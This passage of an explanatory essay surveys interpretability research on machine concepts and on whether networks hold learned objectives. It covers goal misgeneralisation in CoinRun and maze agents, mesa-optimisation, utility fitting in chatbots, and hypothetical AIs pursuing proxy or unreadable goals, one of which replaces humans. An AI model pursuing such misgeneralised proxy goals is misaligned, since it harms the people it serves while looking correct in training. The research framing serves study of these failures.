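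Thomas Heap and colleagues, also in 2025, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In an automated naming test, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature that people can name may therefore reflect a pattern in the text rather than something the network learned.

Naming a feature after what activates it also doesn't always make it human-interpretable, because the name may not describe what the feature does. In 2025 Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov scored features on how well they captured patterns in the input and on whether they had an understandable effect on the output. Few features scored highly on both. For instance, strengthening a feature that is active in passages about dogs might not make the model more likely to write about dogs. When the researchers left out features with little effect on the output, their attempts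 to steer the model worked two to three times as well.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts that people don't have and teach them to some of the best players in the world. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that follows the suggested moves many turns ahead. The researchers assumed that when the search ranks one line of play far above another, the higher-ranked line contains more of some concept, or less of it if the plan is to prevent something.

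They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the activity of one layer. If *z*⁺ is the activity at some step of the preferred line and *z*⁻ is the activity at the same step of the rejected one, *v* has to satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Among the directions that satisfy this, the method picks the one with the smallest total size, |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + |*v*₃| + ..., ignoring minus signs. This makes most entries 0 and so leaves out whatever the concept doesn't need.

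Here is an invented case with three nodes and two steps:

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (6, 4, 1) | (4, 3, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |

Suppose the preferred line must score at least 1 more at each step, since otherwise a direction of all zeros would qualify. The direction (0, 2, 1) gives a lead of exactly 1 at both steps and has a total size of 3. The smallest direction that qualifies is (0.5, 0, 0), with a total size of 0.5, so the concept would depend only on the first node.

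This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. In the real layers, which had thousands of nodes, Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with lines that branched off from it later, which left fewer directions that would fit by accident. Nobody had to label a position or know what the concept was.

The method produced many directions, including some that represented familiar concepts and some that applied to only a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to select concepts that were new and could be taught.

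To find novel concepts, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% of the points in a match between them. The researchers then recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which each set of activity varied. A concept counted as novel if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games, for every number they tried.

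In the layer with the largest difference, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but the filter only compares what players do. It could count an idea as new even if grandmasters know it well and avoid it as too risky.

To test teachability, Schut and colleagues used as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved more this way than by practising on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds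 of ordinary training.

Only 2.4% of the concepts passed this stage, though the rest weren't necessarily unteachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to their rule that the student must agree with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of a concept's test positions. The novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The teachability filter removes concepts that can't be taught to another version of AlphaZero, so the study can't show how common such concepts are. A concept that networks can learn but people can't would pass the filter, and the only sign of it would be that the human players failed to improve.

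The players were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
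|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black to push a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

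In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster found this useful but "not natural", and improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles on this concept to 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. Their summary of the concept, using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, would fit many chess games. The player may therefore have learned something that neither the player nor the researchers could state.

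The evidence for this is thin, though it would be a good example of an unnamed concept that people can learn. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, scored the same on three and did worse on two. With about four puzzles before and four after, one harder puzzle could account for a failure or a success. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12, but the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for the pattern of gains they report.

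Schut and colleagues also had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, as they had for the student networks, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who already search for such moves routinely. They reasonably call the study a proof of concept.

### New words for machine concepts

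If people do learn a machine's concept, they will want a short way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* for neologisms, new words that refer either to human concepts that machines should learn or to machine concepts that people should learn. A familiar word can mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers found a node that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the node's concept probably differed from human sentiment in ways they hadn't yet discovered.

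A language model stores each token as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a new token for a concept and train its numbers without changing the model's other weights. They train it on pairs of responses, one of which fits the concept better. In one example, they taught the model a word for a constraint on response length, then used the word in ordinary requests to control how long the responses were.

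That example goes in the easier direction, because people already knew what they meant by length. In the other direction, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for what the model itself treats as a good response. They could then use the word in a request and see how the model responded, but they acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

In a follow-up study later in 2025, the researchers asked models to explain their new words in ordinary language. They then tested each explanation by putting it in a request in place of the new word and measuring how much of the word's effect it reproduced. If the new word makes 80% of responses fit the concept and the explanation makes only 50% fit, the explanation has left something out. Some explanations contained words that seemed unrelated to the concept but had a similar effect on the model, so an explanation in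 English can evidently work for the model without telling people what the new word means.

Despite their paper's title, Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept might be describable at length in existing words. They argue that without a short word for a concept, people couldn't easily combine it with others, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to invent words, but it doesn't show that machines have concepts that our present language can't express.

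### Descriptions that a network can read back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for describing a language model's internal activity in ordinary text, where a sparse autoencoder would use a list of features. One language model writes a description of a pattern of activity, and a second tries to reproduce the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the reproduction is close to the original, so nobody has to supply labels or choose the concepts in advance.

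This gives a direct measure of what the translation loses. Let *h* be the original activity, *ĥ* the reproduction, and *h̄* the average activity over many texts. The share lost is

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

averaged over many cases. If the original has a squared distance of 25 from the average and the reproduction misses it by a squared distance of 5, the description has lost 20%.

A low loss shows that the second model can use the description, but people may still misread it. Training could, for example, turn "harbour" into a code for a pattern unrelated to harbours, just as a chain of thought can drift when only the answer is rewarded. A description might also contain false details that the second model has learned to ignore. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training, even though the training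 rewarded only the reproduction. Paraphrasing the descriptions is one way to detect a private code. If the second model does much worse with the paraphrases, some of the information was in the choice of words rather than their ordinary meaning.

A high loss is ambiguous too. The activity may contain something that English can't express, the first model may describe it badly, or the second may be bad at turning descriptions back into numbers. More training might reduce the loss, so the loss at any point in training is only an upper limit on what can't be translated.

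### The words a model is ready to say

Another way to find readable concepts is to look for activity that the model itself could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this mainly with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each slope is how much one number in the model's last layer would change if one number in an earlier layer grew a little. The researchers calculate these slopes for the current position in the text and all later ones, then average them over 1,000 texts:

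*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(earlier layer)

Multiplying the earlier layer's activity by *J* gives an estimate of its effect on the last layer. The model's final step then turns this estimate into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that such activity generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. *J* is averaged across texts because activity in any one text might lead to a token for reasons specific to that text.

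In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. "Orange" appeared at the top of the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, after the model had silently chosen soccer as its sport, they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and it answered "Rugby".

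Each token has its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activity that a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can add up to. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. To measure its share for single concepts, they asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded its activity just before it answered, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Typically, only 6–7% of the resulting pattern was in the J-space.

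That small part had most of the influence on which concept the model named. The researchers repeated the soccer experiment in 14 categories, using either the part of each pattern inside the J-space or the part outside it, at the same overall strength. The new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part.

The lens leaves out more than 90% of what goes on in the model, but that share isn't necessarily alien to humans. Gurnee and colleagues looked at sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space and found mostly grammar and low-level bookkeeping, although this check has some of the same search bias because it relies on features that someone could classify. In another experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, though "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers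 asked when the events took place. The model had used a concept that people can easily name, even though the lens didn't show it.

Activity outside the J-space also contributes to what the model can do. After the strongest J-space directions were removed, the model could still judge whether a text was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But under the heaviest removal, its accuracy fell close to zero on questions that required two steps of reasoning without writing them out. Accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell less when the model could write out its steps.

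The lens also has a search bias, because it has directions only for single tokens in the model's vocabulary. It can miss a concept that takes a phrase to express, and a concept with no word at all could appear only as a mixture. After reading "shark", for instance, the model had "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" in its J-space. A reader can see what these words have in common, but couldn't tell from the lens whether a similar list for a strange concept was an accurate description or a set of near misses. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that there is little to read there, but can't rule out that the lens misses something.

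The J-space results also make percentages of lost activity harder to trust. The part of a concept's pattern that the model uses to name the concept can be as little as 6% of the whole. A description could therefore reproduce the other 94% perfectly and score very well as a translation, but leave out the part the model needs to name the concept.

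## When a network has an objective of its own

To have a learned objective, a network must represent a goal and use that goal to choose its actions. Researchers could therefore identify everything a network represents and still not know whether it has an objective, because they would also need to know how it uses those representations. So far, there is much better evidence that networks behave as if they had goals than that they represent goals and use them to choose actions.

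### Why training might produce a search

Programmers choose the training objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. If training produces a network that searches for good actions, nobody chooses the criterion it uses to judge them. Training keeps whichever criterion led to good scores.

Many tasks don't call for a search. A few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. A search becomes useful when situations vary so much that training can't prepare a good response to each one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Training has a total effort *P* to spend on *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own response. Building a search of strength *x* into the network costs *f*(*x*), and training divides the remaining effort among the situations. Each situation then gets

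(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The *x* isn't divided by *N* because the network can run its search again in every situation. Suppose *P* is 10,000 and building a search of strength *x* uses *x*² of it. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 1,000 units of effort without a search, and the best choice of *x* raises this only to 1,002.5. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 10 units without a search and 100 if all of *P* goes into building one.

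A preference for simple networks may also favour search. A list of every turn in one long maze can take up more space than a general method for solving mazes, so even training on a single maze could in principle produce a general solver. A limit on computing time discourages search, because searching takes longer than reacting. Search may also be hard for gradient descent to learn, because each small step has to improve the score and a partly formed search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues raised these theoretical considerations in 2019 and said that the conditions that lead to learned search were very poorly understood.

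### How the two objectives come apart

Even if training does produce a search, it selects networks by their actions, not their goals. Suppose the reward is for lamplight, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which always works after ten seconds. A network whose objective is lamplight and one whose objective is button presses will both press as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but training still can't favor one network over the other, because they act identically.

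Training may favour the wrong objective because it is easier to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain has a reason not to stub its toe without making that calculation.

Such a substitute goal, or proxy, can work well until circumstances change. A robot that tries to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum will clean floors during training, but may later vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. Another robot might aim to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It would clean well as long as it believed that the dirt it removed was destroyed, but less well once it learned that the dirt still existed.

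Hubinger and colleagues expect several proxies to be simpler than the intended objective in most cases. Simplicity here is relative to the network's variables, and a proxy that is simple in those might not be simple in the variables humans use.

### Goals without a search

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a less demanding view, that a system has goals if people can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as though it does. He called this approach the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win and will notice strong moves, whatever is going on inside it.

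Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the goal that a system appears to pursue. They point out that even a brick has one, since it perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a brick. Attributing this goal to the brick is useless because it doesn't help us predict anything. A defender of Dennett can agree, and say that we should attribute a goal to something only when doing so makes prediction easier.

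Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried out a test of whether a system is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the system's path through a grid would be if the system were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the system were following some fixed rule. One simulated system kept going to the square where its goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square, and its probability was only 0.07. The result depends on which rewards and rules the researchers include, and here every candidate goal was a single square.

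Others doubt that a network usually has one goal. According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, mainly in situations like the one where it arrived, so the network develops a collection of tendencies that different circumstances activate. It might approach cheese when cheese is close and otherwise head for a corner, without any overall ranking of cheese and corners. Some of these tendencies could still involve a represented goal, but any single statement of the network's objective would be wrong in some contexts.

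### Different rewards, same choices

Even long observation may not reveal a network's objective. Very different objectives can lead to exactly the same behaviour, even for an agent that always makes the best choice.

Suppose an agent starts in state A and has to reach state C, where the task ends. It can go directly to C for a reward of 5, or go to B for a reward of 0 and then to C for a reward of 10. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, here 0.9. The direct route is worth 5 and the route through B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent goes through B.

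Now give each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Let Φ be 10 for A, −20 for B and 0 for C.

| Move | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) − 10 = −28 | −28 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 30 |
| A to C | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −5 |

The direct route is now worth −5, and the route through B is worth −28 + 0.9 × 30 = −1. Both values have fallen by 10, the potential of A, so the agent still goes through B. Under the original reward, B is a neutral stop on the way to a prize. Under the new one, the agent gets −28 for entering B and 30 for leaving it. Since the agent takes the same route in both cases, we can't tell from its choices which reward it has.

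This works for any potential because the potentials of the states along the way cancel out. On the route through B, the additions come to −Φ(A) + γΦ(B) − γΦ(B) + γ²Φ(C). The Φ(B) terms cancel and Φ(C) is 0 because C is the end, so only −Φ(A) remains. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that the only other kind of change that is safe without knowing more about the environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

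Their purpose was practical, since engineers often add rewards to speed up training. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives an example in which a bicycle loses 1 point for each move and gets a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal. Going forward and then back gains a point overall, so the bicycle does better by repeating these moves for ever than by reaching the goal. Basing the bonus on a potential prevents this, because the bicycle then loses the bonus when it moves back.

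*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that some ambiguity about a reward can remain even with infinite data, but that this is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. In the three-state example, the ambiguity becomes harmful if the agent's patience changes. With γ at 0.6 and the rewards in the table unchanged, the original reward still favours the route through B, by 6 to 5, but the new reward favours the direct route, by −5 to −10.

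A potential could also be a list of random numbers that nobody could summarise. That doesn't make every objective potentially unintelligible, because while γ stays the same, anyone who knows the original reward can predict all the agent's choices, which is what being human-interpretable requires. The result means that behaviour can't reveal exactly what a network represents, but it isn't an example of a goal that people can't understand.

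### Separating a goal from the skill in pursuing it

The ambiguity gets much worse if the agent may make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases. Their argument is about inferring what humans want, but it applies to any agent.

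Suppose a woman walks to a café every morning and orders coffee. Here are four explanations:

- She likes coffee and is good at getting it.
- She dislikes coffee and is perfectly bad at avoiding it.
- She has no preferences and follows a fixed routine.
- Her only goal at each moment is to do whatever she in fact does.

We can extend each explanation to cover everything she would do in every possible situation. They will then all predict the same behaviour, so observing her more can't help us choose between them.

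Armstrong and Mindermann find that the last three explanations are surprisingly simple, even though they seem absurdly complicated, when complexity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one. Suppose that a full description of her behaviour takes a million bits. Any planner and reward that explain her behaviour also generate that description, so together they can't take much less than a million bits. The fixed routine needs only the description and a short instruction to follow it, so it is almost as simple as an explanation can be. The second explanation only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, one on the reward and one on the planner.

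The sensible explanation is probably longer than the routine, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. The rest of the argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation had a very short name.

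People still often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and which mistakes they make, and that these assumptions can't come only from observation and a preference for simple explanations. The assumptions may be good ones for people, but there is less reason to trust them for a network, because it lacks human experiences such as hunger and tiredness.

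Researchers can examine and change a network's internals, though. If one part holds a goal and another part plans, changing the first should make the network head somewhere else just as skilfully, which a fixed routine wouldn't do. The ambiguity from the two minus signs would remain, but it doesn't affect predictions, because a network that maximises nearness to a coin behaves the same way as one that minimises distance from it.

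### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate experimentally what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which a network stays capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. In their best-known case, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

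When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes get it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) therefore compared how often a trained agent got the coin (59.13% of levels) with a baseline rate (55.50%). The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

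The agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. But the system's critic, which estimates future reward to guide training, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall. Whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The part that acted and the part that evaluated had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin, so this system had no single objective.

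The other games produced different proxies. In one, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were valuable. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed which keys it was carrying.

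None of this establishes a learned objective in the strict sense, and Langosco and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated learned search. An agent can run right by reflex, without representing any destination. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent ignored the coin because it had never learned to detect it, not because it preferred something else.

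### Cheese and boxes

Experiments that change a network's internal activity provide stronger evidence. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues, including Turner, studied a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always near the top right corner during training. They identified eleven channels, each a grid of activity laid out like the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing this activity, they could partly control where the mouse went, as one would expect if the channels held a goal. But the mouse often went to the corner regardless of where the cheese was. They concluded that the network had several goals that depended on context, much as shard theory predicts.

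Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained on the puzzle represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They describe the representation as causal, meaning that the network acts on it. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), earlier researchers had found that the network solved 4.7% more levels when it processed the starting position ten times before moving, which gave it extra time to compute.

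The network learned on its own to gain time for planning by sometimes walking in circles at the start of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improves over the first few steps and that training rewards this pacing. Someone who inferred the network's goals from its behaviour alone might have concluded that walking in circles was one of them.

This is good evidence that the network plans, but not that it has an objective, meaning a criterion for choosing between plans. A network could build a plan by extending paths between boxes and targets, without ever scoring whole plans against a stored criterion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* works out much of the mechanism that builds the plan. To show a learned objective as Hubinger and colleagues define it, researchers would also need to find such a criterion and show that changing it makes the network plan just as well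 for a different goal.

### Fitting a utility function to a chatbot

Language models can answer questions about what they prefer, so researchers can test whether their answers are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first. A model that always answers "A" therefore appears indifferent between the two outcomes.

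From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below

(μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)

If the two averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, this equals 1, and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities fits well, the preferences don't form a coherent ranking. For example, the model might prefer the parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday, and the holiday to the parrot.

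Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Probes could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which presumably none of its developers intended.

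Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They also find that larger models have similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data explains this. A model could therefore have learned a coherent ranking of outcomes from human writing about which ones are better, and it might not act on that ranking in other tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this directly. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. The requests came in pairs, one promising an outcome the model ranked high and the other an outcome it ranked low. Other language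 models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been promised.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they hadn't already been doing their best. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the promised outcomes altogether. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so that effect may come from a specific trained tendency rather than a general ranking of outcomes.

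Zhou and Ackerman infer that coherent choices aren't evidence that a preference motivates a model elsewhere. One could object that a model may not believe in the sponsor, or that people with sincere preferences don't always write better for a cause they like. But if a utility function were a model's objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, it should affect more than answers to questions about itself. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. On present evidence, the utilities predict what a model will choose or recommend much better than how hard it will work.

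A model's choices may depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions that a model's answers should meet to count as stable preferences. One is that two labels for the same option should be equally likely. Another is independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third option shouldn't change the relative odds of the first two. If a model met these conditions in each of two settings but ranked outcomes differently between them, it would be coherent within each setting but have no single objective.

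### Goals that someone thought of first

In all these experiments, researchers began with goals they could state. Langosco and colleagues proposed "move right" and "move to the wall", and used the permeable wall to distinguish between them. They acknowledge that other objectives might explain the behaviour in their games. Mini and colleagues looked for the cheese in the network because people had made it the reward. Mazeika and colleagues could find preferences only among outcomes they had described in English.

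A candidate objective that passes such tests is still informative. "Move right" correctly predicted what the agent would do at a kind of wall it had never encountered, and a human-interpretable objective has to support predictions like this. But such successes don't show that people can state every objective a network might have, just as finding human concepts with probes doesn't show that a network has no other concepts.

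People might not recognise an objective that nobody had thought of as an objective. Langosco and colleagues could recognise goal misgeneralisation because running to the end of a level is obviously purposeful. Each candidate goal in their grid test was a single square, so a system that skilfully pursued a complicated pattern of squares would have matched none of them. The test could then have classified the system as a device following a fixed rule, and a person watching might well have thought it was broken.

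## What an objective with no human translation would look like

A system that skilfully pursued a complicated pattern of squares might look broken, but someone could still work out the pattern and use it to predict the system's next move. Its objective would have a human translation, even if an odd one. The same is true of most of the strange goals people have imagined for machines. A goal would be untranslatable only if people who had studied the system closely still could not predict what it would do.

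### From odd goals to unreadable ones

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for building machines whose only goal is to find simple explanations for everything they observe. He expected them to value people because people produce science and art. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, reply that such a machine could meet its goal much better without us, by building devices that turn a short number, called a seed, into complicated output. Suppose a device turns the seed 7 into a million digits that look random. Once the machine learns the seed and the device's rule, it has a very short explanation for a million observations, and it can repeat this with the seed 8.

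A world full of these devices would seem pointless to us, but we can interpret the goal behind them. It fits into one sentence, which Yudkowsky used to predict the devices.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an experiment from the late 1970s in which the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles for slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae. Here too, people knew the criterion and were surprised only by how the beetles met it. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the warning from such cases that optimisation won't necessarily find solutions people would like, which holds even when the goal can be put in human terms.

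A goal is harder to interpret if it refers to something that people have no concept of. Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, points out that an agent's goals are about things in its model of the world, so even a machine that only maximises paperclips needs a concept of paperclips. If a network's model contains a variable *u* that matches no human concept, its goal could be "make *u* large". That goal is short, but people can't use it to predict anything until they know what *u* is. Whether it counts as uninterpretable depends on whether people could ever learn what *u* is.

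A goal can also be unreadable because it is made of many unrelated parts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the values of living things are like this. They evolved many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, at different times and for different contexts, so no single utility function could calculate the overall value of an outcome. That conclusion is too strong if the function can take the context as an input, because a long enough table could then record what the organism prefers in each context, though there may well be no short version of that table.

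Suppose a network has 40 tendencies, each of which is either active or inactive in a given situation. People need to learn only 40 rules if the effects add up, but 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, if every combination has its own effect. A patchwork of tendencies counts as uninterpretable only if they interact in this second way, because then no description much shorter than the network itself will predict what it does. Each tendency might be ordinary, but the full description would be too long for people to learn. Some people would say that such a network has no objective at all.

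A goal is easiest to misread when the human description of it is only slightly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) imagines a machine that aims to keep humans around but whose concept of "humans" doesn't match ours. It would replace us with something that used fewer resources and still counted as human by its own concept. The description "keeps humans around" might predict its behaviour for years before failing.

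A goal that has been described wrongly may still have a correct description. If the machine's concept turned out to be "anything that answers to a name", the goal would be an odd proxy like Schmidhuber's. The goal would be uninterpretable if the concept matched nothing that people could learn.

### A fish farm and two unnamed variables

Suppose a network runs a fish farm. It reads thousands of sensors that measure the water's chemistry, vibrations and electric fields. The owners want healthy fish, and the network's reward in training is the percentage of fish that are healthy. The network predicts the outcome of each possible plan, calculates two internal variables, *u* and *v*, for that outcome, and picks the plan with the highest *q* = *u* − 2*v*.

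| Outcome | Healthy fish | *u* | *v* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 9 | 0.5 | 8 |
| B | 80% | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 60% | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 30% | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| E | 10% | 11 | 1 | 9 |

Only outcomes A to D are possible during training. In each of the six pairs they form, *q* is higher for the outcome with more healthy fish. The network therefore always receives the highest reward available, and training does not push it to choose differently. Then the owners install a new pump, which makes outcome E possible. E is the worst of the five for the fish, but it has the highest *q*, so the network chooses it.

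An observer with full access to the network could read off the formula, trace *u* and *v* back to the sensors, and change *q* to see what happens. If they add 3 to the *q* of outcome B when the network is choosing between A and B, B's score rises from 6 to 9, and the network carries out the plan for B just as skilfully. This is much better evidence than the network's choices alone, since many different rewards can lead to the same choices. The observer could also feed in a description of outcome E and learn that the network would choose it.

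They couldn't say what outcomes with a high *q* have in common. They might guess that *u* measures how calm the water is, because the calmer tanks had a higher *u* in training. If the water in outcome E is rough, the guess fails, and they don't know whether E is a rare exception or one of thousands of outcomes that the network would rank above healthy fish. They can check any outcome they think of by running the network, but they have no description they could use to choose which ones to check.

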